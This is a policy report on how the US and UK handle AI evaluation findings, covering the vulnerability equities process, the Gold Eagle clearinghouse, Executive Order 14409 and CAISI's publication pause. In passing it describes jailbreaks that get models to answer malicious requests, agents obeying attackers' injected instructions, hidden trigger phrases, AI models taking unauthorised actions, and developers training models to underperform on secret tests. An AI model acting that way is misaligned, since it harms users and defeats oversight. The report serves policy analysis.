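The cases also lack a proper comparison group. Britain and the United States have competed commercially, suffered leaks and quarrelled throughout the eighty years of the UKUSA agreement, and have mostly kept sharing. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is 1946, when the two countries agreed to exchange almost all their intercepts and then stopped exchanging atomic secrets. The closeness of the alliance cannot explain the difference, but the subject might, since only the United States could yet build the bomb. Who made each decision may have mattered as much, because intelligence officials negotiated the intercept agreement in secret, while Congress wrote the atomic restrictions without knowing what Roosevelt had promised.

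## Which AI findings the existing processes would cover

The Equities Review Board considers vulnerabilities, so it would see an AI finding only if the finding counts as a vulnerability. Of the five kinds of finding, only a flaw that a model discovers in somebody else's software clearly qualifies. Some weaknesses in safeguards might qualify, but a capability level, a harmful behaviour or a test method almost never would. Officials can still share a finding that falls outside the process, but no procedure requires them to decide whether to.

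### The charter's definitions

Under the U.S. Government's charter, a vulnerability is a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It must also be newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter counts a flaw as publicly known once "the vendor is aware of its existence", even if nobody else has heard of it, according to the definition reproduced by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates software repairs. The charter also excludes the misuse of a device's available features to make it do something non-standard.

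Suppose CAISI tests a model's hacking skills by giving it the router's code, and the model finds the flaw from the earlier example. Under the charter, CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, would have to submit the flaw for review because someone could exploit it and the manufacturer does not know about it. It doesn't matter that a machine found it. Something similar has already happened at OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days on its own during evaluation, according to a September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure policy. The charter did not apply in that case because OpenAI is not a government agency.

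CAISI could probably skip the review too, because the charter exempts flaws found in security research that officials intend to disclose quickly. But evaluators from other agencies can take part in CAISI's tests, and if one of them wanted to keep the router flaw secret, the case would presumably go to the board. Intelligence agencies can also search for flaws with AI themselves. The CyberWire mentioned the NSA's reported use of Claude Mythos, and any zero-day the NSA finds that way is subject to the ordinary rules.

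It is less clear what would happen in Britain, because AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while GCHQ runs the Equities Process. In 2022 IPCO asked how GCHQ makes sure the process considers flaws found elsewhere in government, and the same question applies to AISI.

A dangerous capability fails the charter's test for two reasons. First, a model that can break into a company's network is working as its developer built it, and a criminal who uses it for an attack is misusing an available feature. Second, even if officials called the capability a weakness, the developer would normally know about it, because the institutes share their results with developers.

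It makes sense to treat a software flaw as public once its maker knows about it, because the maker can then patch it. Under the same definition, an AI capability would be public as soon as its developer knew about it, even if no other government did.

Sometimes the developer does not know about a capability either, but that does not make the capability a weakness in its product. The institutes can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and test it without the developer's help. The United States also has a classified test of cyber capability, under a June 2026 executive order that leaves officials to share the results with developers "as appropriate".

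Weaknesses in safeguards are harder to classify. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent would have let an intruder take control of the computers it was using, so they fitted the definition until CAISI told OpenAI about them. But a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison gives nobody access to another person's data. Officials could argue that the chatbot's filter is a security control and that the jailbreak exploits a weakness in it. They could also argue that the user has only misused an available feature by typing words into a box meant for words. An agency that wanted to keep a jailbreak out of the review could therefore make a respectable case.

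A model's harmful behaviour is more like a vulnerability if an outsider can trigger it reliably, for example with a hidden phrase that makes the model leak its user's files. Harmful behaviour does not in itself give an attacker access, even when it is as serious as the unauthorised actions AISI reported in July 2026.

| Finding | Is it a weakness that someone could exploit? | Does the maker usually know? | Would the VEP cover it? |
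|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | No | Yes | No |
| Weakness in safeguards | Yes if it exposes users' systems or data; otherwise disputed | Not until the institute reports it | Possibly, if officials do not plan to report it quickly |
| Harmful behaviour | Only if an outsider can trigger it | Usually | Rarely |
| Test methods and materials | No | Sometimes | No |
| Flaw in other software | Yes | No | Yes, if officials do not plan to report it quickly |

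### From discovery to patch

The last row would hardly have mattered until recently. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, an AI model first discovered an unknown vulnerability in 2024, and reported discoveries stayed in the single or double digits through most of 2025. IAPS counts more than 500 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and thousands of serious flaws for Claude Mythos Preview.

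Companies rather than governments handle most of the published discoveries. Anthropic uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms try to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which were as follows on 2 November 2026:

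| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That share should rise, because some of the reports were recent and those sent without review may include false alarms. But patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. Techzine reported in May 2026 that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

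Large companies can move faster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find 271 flaws that it fixed in a single update, according to The CyberWire. Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed about 972 flaws, a record, although the post on Schneier on Security (2026), the blog of security expert Bruce Schneier, does not attribute them to AI.

The table also implies that Anthropic has a large store of flaws that the makers may not know about. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those they reviewed, which leaves as many as 4,147. The true number is lower because other people had already reported some of these. In 2016, Jason Healey estimated that the whole US government held dozens. The comparison is rough, because agencies keep flaws they can use, whereas many of Anthropic's may be hard to exploit. Anthropic also holds them because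 it lacks the capacity to report them faster, not because it wants to use them. But they would be just as useful to a thief whatever the reason for holding them. The VEP does not apply to a company's own discoveries.

Anthropic lets outsiders see the size of its backlog, which neither the American nor the British government does. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the hash. The list of hashes had 7,349 entries in early November.

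Anthropic currently gives makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. For reports it makes from 1 January 2027, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also shortens this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic may grant extensions, and it normally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

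These deadlines are short compared with the VEP, where a disputed case can take the board about two months even without an appeal. If the NSA and Anthropic found the same flaw in the same week, Anthropic could tell the maker and warn the public before the board decided whether to keep the flaw secret.

### Gold Eagle

The US government has set up a channel for flaws that AI discovers, called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order tells the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop participants from searching the same code twice, check the flaws they find, and help distribute patches in order of urgency.

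The law firm Steptoe dates Gold Eagle's launch to 14 July 2026. Reports of software flaws come in through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the parent of CERT/CC. A spokesman for the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank the reports before passing them to CERT/CC, which may then contact the software's maker. A senior official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would also search for flaws itself, using closed models such as Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

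The extent of the NSA's role in the clearinghouse is unclear. The order requires the Treasury to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary), who acts through the NSA's director. Steptoe lists the director among the officials who make up the clearinghouse. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) named the Department of War as a partner but did not mention the NSA.

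Neither the order nor the announcement mentions the VEP. The charter could apply, because it covers flaws of which the government "obtains knowledge", which is broad enough to include flaws that companies report. But participants send flaws to Gold Eagle to get them fixed, so the exemption for rapid disclosure probably covers most of them. Sending each one to the board would also be impractical, since Anthropic alone has reported thousands and the board meets monthly.

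Skipping the board does no harm if every flaw goes promptly to the maker, but delays are more worrying. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size, and the outlet warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. Neither the order nor the announcement prohibits an intelligence agency from using a flaw before the maker receives the report. There is no public evidence that any agency has done so, but a rule against it would have few drawbacks and would reassure foreign companies that might otherwise hesitate to report.

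China's reporting rule raises a similar worry, but the rule is compulsory, while Gold Eagle is voluntary for companies. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting flaws to the makers first and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination.

Collecting unpatched flaws in one place also creates a target, as the theft of EternalBlue showed. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris asked why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could hit "one bug jackpot". An official said at the clearinghouse's launch that administrators were building a way to distribute the flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

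Critics also doubt that the clearinghouse is necessary. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well. He would rather see the government rebuild its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress tasked with warning people about flaws. Moussouris, however, thinks a clearinghouse could be valuable if it removed duplicate and mistaken reports before they reached overworked maintainers.

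Its legal basis was uncertain when it began. The official at the launch said it depended on a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein explained that the law protects companies from liability and was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The firm advised participants to seek other protection, such as contract terms, in case Congress did not renew the law.

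Foreign governments have no announced role in Gold Eagle. The order does not mention them. The White House named only American agencies and described the infrastructure companies as American. Luta Security notes that British, Dutch and Japanese cybersecurity bodies signed guidance with CISA and the NSA on running a disclosure programme, but that guidance is separate from the clearinghouse.

Allies still benefit from the patches, but they have less influence over which flaws get attention first. Gold Eagle ranks flaws for American infrastructure, so one that mainly threatens Australian waterworks might wait.

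Flaws that AI finds in secret government systems raise a different question. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June 2026 that testing of Mythos had found such flaws. If only the American government uses the software, keeping a flaw open has no intelligence value and officials should repair it. If the software is a commercial product, the charter's usual questions apply. Allies have a stake when their armed forces use the same equipment, but they might hear about the flaw only through a classified channel, with the markings and permissions that requires.

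### Where AI findings differ from software flaws

The warning about incomplete patches for AI systems comes from *Securing AI*, a 2022 CSET paper by Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman that predates ChatGPT. They asked whether the software industry's routine of reporting a flaw to the maker, waiting for a patch and then publishing would work for machine learning. A programmer can often fix a router by correcting a few lines of code, but a model's weakness may come from everything it learned in training, so its developer may have to retrain it.

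Their concern still applies to jailbreaks, but some developers can now deploy fixes more easily than the router's manufacturer can. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it can add a filter for all its users at once, while the manufacturer must wait for every hospital to install the patch. Open-weight models are harder to fix than the router, because people can keep using the old copy and remove any safeguards the developer adds.

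A capability is harder still to remove. The skill that lets a model find software flaws for a criminal also lets it find flaws in Firefox for Mozilla, so training it out would take it away from defenders too. The developer can limit who uses its model, but that doesn't affect other companies' models.

A jailbreak that defeats one company's model may also work on a rival's, so an institute that tells only the company whose model it tested may leave others exposed. The software industry has a similar problem, since a flaw in a shared code library affects every product that contains it. Anthropic's policy for such cases is to notify all affected parties before publishing. An institute could do the same with a jailbreak, but it would have to give one developer's confidential test results to that developer's competitors.

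A May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) discussed a jailbreak that experts had developed in six hours, and estimated that one such weakness in a leading model could affect hundreds of millions of people who use products built on it. The newsletter argued that the forms, severity scores and deadlines of existing disclosure programmes were not designed for weaknesses that affect so many people. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model is neither the developer nor a government, but it might need a warning as much as the developer does.

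Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier than publishing most software flaws, because readers can use it without first writing an exploit. This is a good reason to keep the wording secret, but a weak one for hiding the jailbreak's existence from a partner state. An institute can report that it broke a model's safeguards, and how long that took, without revealing the method.

The largest difference is what a government gains from secrecy. If the NSA disclosed the router flaw, it would lose its access to the smuggler's traffic. Knowing that a model is good at hacking gives it no such access, and the model remains just as good after an ally learns about it. The government may still want to keep the knowledge from rivals, or to stop its targets from preparing, but it loses much less by telling a discreet ally than it would by disclosing a zero-day, so *V* in the earlier rule is usually small.

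The security company Rapid7 has called for updating the VEP to take account of AI, and for a standard way for AI companies to disclose what their models can do. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) presents an article on the growing tension between offensive and defensive equities. If model capabilities fall outside the charter's definition, shorter deadlines or more staff for the board would not bring them under the process.

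### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, CAISI tests an unreleased American model on the software of an Australian company's industrial controller. The controller sets the chlorine dose at 3,000 waterworks in Australia and 40 in the United States. The model finds three serious flaws, and CAISI's experts confirm that anyone who can reach a plant's network could use them to change the dose.

CAISI now has two kinds of finding. The first is the three zero-days, which the VEP covers unless officials plan to disclose them quickly. The second is that the model can find such flaws, and the VEP does not cover that knowledge. The table applies the main questions from Annex B, the charter's list of considerations, to both kinds.

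| Annex B question, in brief | The three flaws | The model's ability to find them |
|---|---|---|
| How widely do people use the product? | 3,000 Australian plants and 40 American ones | No answer, because the model may work on many other controllers |
| What access does an attacker need? | A connection to a plant's network | Access to this model or an equally good one |
| How likely are attackers to find out? | Likely once they have a similar model | Open models may catch up in four to seven months |
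| How much harm could follow? | Unsafe water at any plant they reach | No answer, because nobody knows how many more flaws there are |
| Will the maker produce a good patch? | Probably | No answer, because there is nothing to patch |
| Will enough American users install it? | At most 40 plants | No answer, for the same reason |
| How useful is it for operations? | Hardly at all, unless an adversary uses the controller | Very useful if the model can search an adversary's systems |
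| Would disclosure expose sources or methods? | Probably not | Possibly, if the test was classified |
| What if industry learned that the government knew? | The controller's maker might resent any delay | The model's developer might fear for its confidential results |
| What if other countries learned? | Australia would ask why nobody had told it | Australia would ask the same question |

The board can answer every question about the three flaws, and it would probably disclose them because they have little intelligence value. The patch would then protect the Australian plants as well. But when the board considers how widely the controller is installed, it would count only the 40 American plants and leave out the 3,000 in Australia. If an adversary's waterworks used the same controller, the flaws would be valuable to the NSA, and officials who considered only American users might decide to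 keep them secret.

Four of the ten questions have no answer when applied to the model's ability. Three of them assume a single product with a single flaw, or a patch that someone can install. The question about harm makes sense, but CAISI cannot answer it from a single test.

The missing answer about harm matters because patching three flaws may barely help. Suppose the controller's software contains 30 serious flaws and each run of the model has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each one, so a run finds three on average. A criminal who later runs an equally good model once on the original software has a 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 per cent, chance of finding at least one flaw. If the company has patched three flaws by then, the chance is still 1 − 0.9^27, or 94 per cent.

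That calculation assumes that each run finds flaws independently. If the model keeps finding the same three because they are the easiest to find, patching them would remove nearly all the danger. CAISI could learn which is closer to the truth by repeating the test. If two runs each found three flaws and had one in common, a standard estimate would put the total at nine (3 × 3 ÷ 1), though with such small numbers that estimate could be far off.

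Australia would therefore want to know about the model as well as the flaws. Its water authorities could disconnect controllers from the internet before criminals obtained a similar model, which would protect the plants even against flaws that nobody had found yet. CAISI could give that warning without describing any of the flaws. The controller's maker would benefit most from using the model to search for the remaining flaws, but it would need permission from the American developer, which has not yet released the model.

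## How the United States stopped publishing its AI evaluations in 2026

Before June 2026, an Australian official could go to CAISI's website and read some of its findings about what AI models could do. The most prominent findings were about models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models.

CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025, after running three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 sets of tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12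 times more likely than agents running on the American models to obey an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, took the results to mean that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used a method from exam scoring that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student at the same time, with AI models as the students. CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 a score of 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 was level with American models about two months old on DeepSeek's own tests, but with a model about eight months old on CAISI's tests, some of which the public had never seen. That six-month difference is large for an official deciding how soon to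 prepare for a new kind of attack.

CAISI was clearly selective about which models it covered. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and NIST's announcement mentions no similar instruction for American ones. There is less reason to suspect that it chose which results to report. It picked the tests for V4 before it saw the scores, and it reported that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. It also published the American models' scores alongside the Chinese ones, reporting, for example, that GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of a set of difficult hacking challenges.

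CAISI also published flaws in an American product, ChatGPT Agent, but only after OpenAI had fixed them. It would have gained little by waiting for DeepSeek to fix its models, because the jailbreak was already common and people could keep using the unfixed copies they had downloaded.

Officials were already withholding most of CAISI's results from the public before anyone told the centre to stop publishing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and its website showed only a handful. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since one published report can cover several models. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency.

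### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 moved the most sensitive testing towards the intelligence agencies. Section 3 required the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security to set up two things by 1 August, in consultation with several White House officials and the Commerce Department (acting through NIST).

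One was a classified set of tests of how good AI models are at hacking. A model that passes the threshold set by the tests becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials in the Department of War. The Federal Register text does not list the Commerce Department among those the director must consult about a designation, although the department's CAISI has the most public experience in the government of testing these models.

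Officials are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define that phrase or set a deadline for giving developers their results.

The other was a voluntary framework for the companies. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that use it early. The government helps choose these partners to protect critical infrastructure. Section 3 also rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

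Section 3 does not mention allied governments. The order does not define "trusted partner", so a foreign body could perhaps become one, but nothing in the text requires officials to consider it. In the earlier waterworks example, the developer might learn its model's score, and American plants might get early access to search their own equipment. Australia's water authorities would depend on US officials choosing to tell them.

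### The reported halt

On 9 June, a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. People familiar with the matter said some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may also reflect a contest over who controls AI testing.

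Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to secure important systems, but asked the two men to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The second argument shows why a government might publish some findings and not others, since a report on DeepSeek's weaknesses helps American companies compete and a report on an American model's weaknesses could hurt them.

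Budd also wrote that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers. The order's text is less definite. It gives the director the power to designate models but leaves sharing the assessments to the three departments that run the tests.

CAISI continued to publish some evaluations. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it had completed on 8 July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, but that it lagged behind the best American models. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI also dates from July, and NIST's list of CAISI updates has a later entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

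All three models are Chinese. The pause may have covered only American models, or officials may have relaxed it after a few weeks. They may also have made an exception because the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish on Chinese models. No public document shows which explanation is correct. But the centre published reports after 9 June, so the phrase "stopped publishing", used in several news stories, is too broad. It is safer to conclude that the centre kept publishing about Chinese models and that no new evaluation devoted to an American model appeared on NIST's list.

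### The framework and the lawsuit

On 4 August, officials met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to go through the voluntary framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

By then the government was already reviewing models. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these actions made the framework "voluntary" in name only, since every developer could see what had happened to Anthropic. He accepted that the action against Anthropic may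 have been legitimate, but wanted Congress to require public disclosure and give companies access to the courts.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework on 7 August. It also asked which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained the group's concern that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress, which products companies could release and which customers could use them.

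The science office soon produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out almost everything except evidence that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had joined the discussion. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month.

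The government refused to release anything further on 30 October. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and claimed that the law exempted every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information; internal advice |
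| Draft executive order, dated 24 May, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages, mostly emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and one day before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to its chosen partners. Even without the messages' contents, the timing suggests that officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had finished writing the rules.

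In the documents it reviewed in early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal to release the framework. The refusal is so far only the administration's position, and a judge could still order the government to release some of the pages.

### Who the centre answers to

During the lawsuit, the White House tightened its control of the centre. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited an unnamed White House official who attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre six months earlier.

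On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried, described a centre that already had little independence. Its director had lasted only days in April, the replacement had resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

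Some critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. A director in the Commerce Department who wanted to publish an awkward result would at least have had a department to argue for it. Staff who answer to Cairncross would have to ask one of the men who reportedly ordered the pause.

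The most recent entries on NIST's list are guidance documents. One covers how to prepare for incidents when training or testing AI systems. Another, a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers how to measure how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. These documents can help another government run its own tests, but they do not include the centre's results from testing particular American models.

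### The security case and its critics

Officials have only partly explained the secrecy in public. The Wall Street Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Claude Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In October the government's lawyers wrote that releasing the framework records "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

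There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that classifying them stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid designation. Precise results might also be sensitive if they showed a criminal which model to steal or which kind of attack to try.

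These reasons are much weaker for the rules of the framework. A seven-page document could describe who makes each decision, how long a review takes and how a company can object, without revealing any test questions. If one paragraph gave the threshold, officials could remove it and publish the rest. They say that no part of the records can be separated in this way. Outsiders can't easily judge that claim, but it is surprising for a document that officials discussed with many companies.

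Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and argued that a country cannot regulate its most important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secrecy made corruption more likely, along with mistakes that outsiders could have caught. Such mistakes can happen without bad faith. Herr and colleagues had to correct their first published rediscovery rate, and nobody outside the government can check a classified threshold for similar errors.

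Hickok was also concerned about oversight, because Section 3 does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. She predicted that few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, and that the order would encourage allies to look for other suppliers. Her forecast may prove wrong, but an ally that cannot see the test does have to rely on the word of an agency that also hacks into computers.

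The Congressional Research Service pointed out that gathering sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems gives attackers a reason to target those systems, which complicates the security case for withholding findings. Classification does not remove this risk, since the NSA lost the EternalBlue exploit while trying to keep it secret.

### Comparison with the VEP

The VEP governs the disclosure of software flaws, while Section 3 sets out which models are covered and who sees the assessments. But in both cases, officials know something about a commercial product that could help other people protect themselves. The table compares the VEP's charter and the reporting law with the public text of Section 3.

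| | VEP | Section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A board of ten departments and agencies, by consensus or vote | The NSA's director designates models after consulting others; three departments handle the assessments |
| What is the default? | Disclosure, unless there is an overriding interest in secrecy | None; officials share assessments "as appropriate" |
| What are the deadlines? | Five business days to respond to a proposal, seven for talks and, when possible, seven to tell the maker | 60 days to set up the process and up to 30 days of access, but none for sharing results |
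| Who can appeal? | Any agency with an equity, to the National Security Council | Nobody |
| When must officials review what they keep secret? | Every year | Never |
| Who receives reports? | Congress receives classified figures, and the public should receive a count of disclosures | Nobody |

The lack of a default toward disclosure may matter most for withholding. An agency that wants to retain the router flaw has to propose doing so, and another agency can object. But an official who never shares an assessment of an AI model breaks no rule in Section 3 and may not have made a decision at all, in which case an inspector will have no record to read later.

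The choice of decision-maker also affects allies. The State Department can speak up for allies on the VEP's board. Section 3 gives the department no named role, although officials can bring in other agencies "as appropriate". The NSA's director has an interest in models that are good at hacking, because the agency could use them. The NSA has to persuade other departments on the VEP's board, but under Section 3 its director only has to consult them.

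Some of these differences make sense. The VEP would be too slow for a model that the government may have for only 30 days. The NSA probably has the best staff for judging hacking ability, so it is reasonable to let one qualified official decide. But the need for speed doesn't justify skipping a later review, because the director could designate a model in a day and other departments could still check every six months whether the results need to stay secret.

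The unpublished framework might contain an appeal, a deadline or a duty to consider allies. If it does, publishing those clauses would answer several of the critics with little downside. Partial publication is possible, since the VEP has a public charter and keeps its sensitive exceptions in a classified annex.

The VEP also began in secret, and its first policy became public only because of a lawsuit. The framework is at a similar stage now, so it would be unfair to compare its first few months with the VEP after years of leaks, litigation and pressure from Congress. The framework may not open up in the same way, however, because officials revealed the VEP to defend themselves over Heartbleed.

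### Withholding from the public and from allies

The events of 2026 are evidence that the United States withheld findings from the public, but not that it withheld them from allies. The June pause reportedly concerned public reports, and the lawsuit is about an American group's right to see American records. Officials could have withheld both the reports and the records and still sent every result to London over a classified network.

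CAISI's July assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI shows that the two institutes were still working together a month after the reported halt. It is weak evidence that they still cooperate on American models, because testing Kimi K3 did not require either government to reveal a company's secrets or give up an advantage over the other.

The list of trusted partners would be more revealing. It would show whether the United States has been giving foreign organisations, such as British hospitals or Australian waterworks, early access to its most capable models. If every partner is American, allies have missed at least one way to prepare. The government has withheld all 46 pages that would answer this question.

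Countries without a private sharing agreement have more to lose from the halt than Britain does. Their governments could read the DeepSeek reports, including the scores for American models, on the same day as everyone else. If CAISI publishes less about American models, they lose information even though nobody in Washington decided to withhold anything from them.

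## What AI institutes have shared with partner states

Partner states may still privately receive findings that CAISI no longer publishes. Any such sharing is voluntary, because none of the main agreements between the institutes requires them to share findings.

### What the agreements promise

Britain and the United States signed the broadest agreement on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes "intend to" share information "across the breadth of their activities", in accordance with national laws and contracts.

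That wording could cover a capability level, a jailbreak or a test method. But an institute can withhold a result without breaking a promise, and a developer's confidentiality terms override the intention to share. The summary has no deadline and no provision for either institute to tell the other when it withholds something. The 1956 UKUSA text was much stricter, because Britain and the United States had to notify each other even when they withheld only a method.

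AISI described the 2024 agreement as also covering shared "model access", which the government's summary does not list.

The two governments signed a wider technology deal on 18 September 2025. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding*, published by the White House, CAISI and AISI are to work towards best practices in measurement, improve understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. The clause on the institutes does not mention sharing findings. The deal is not legally binding. It does not change existing agreements, so the intention from 2024 presumably still stands.

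Three months later the United States suspended the deal. British officials said this followed American demands for concessions in other areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). As with intelligence for Ukraine, Washington apparently used cooperation in one area as leverage in another. But the suspension did not end joint work between CAISI and AISI, which tested Kimi K3 together the following July.

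In May 2024, a wider group of ten countries and the European Union made a looser commitment. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), they agreed on steps that "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate". That November, institutes from nine countries and the European Commission launched a network to build on the statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Kenya joined at the launch, but Germany and Italy, which had backed the Seoul statement, were not founding members.

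In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and the group shifted its focus to the science of measurement. The American aims are partly national, as CAISI said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

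The network's first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), explains how to choose and run automated tests. It does not cover attacks on safeguards or the interpretation of results, and it has no section on passing results between governments. A common method helps a country like Australia test the models it can obtain and compare the scores with Britain's, but does not help it with models it cannot obtain.

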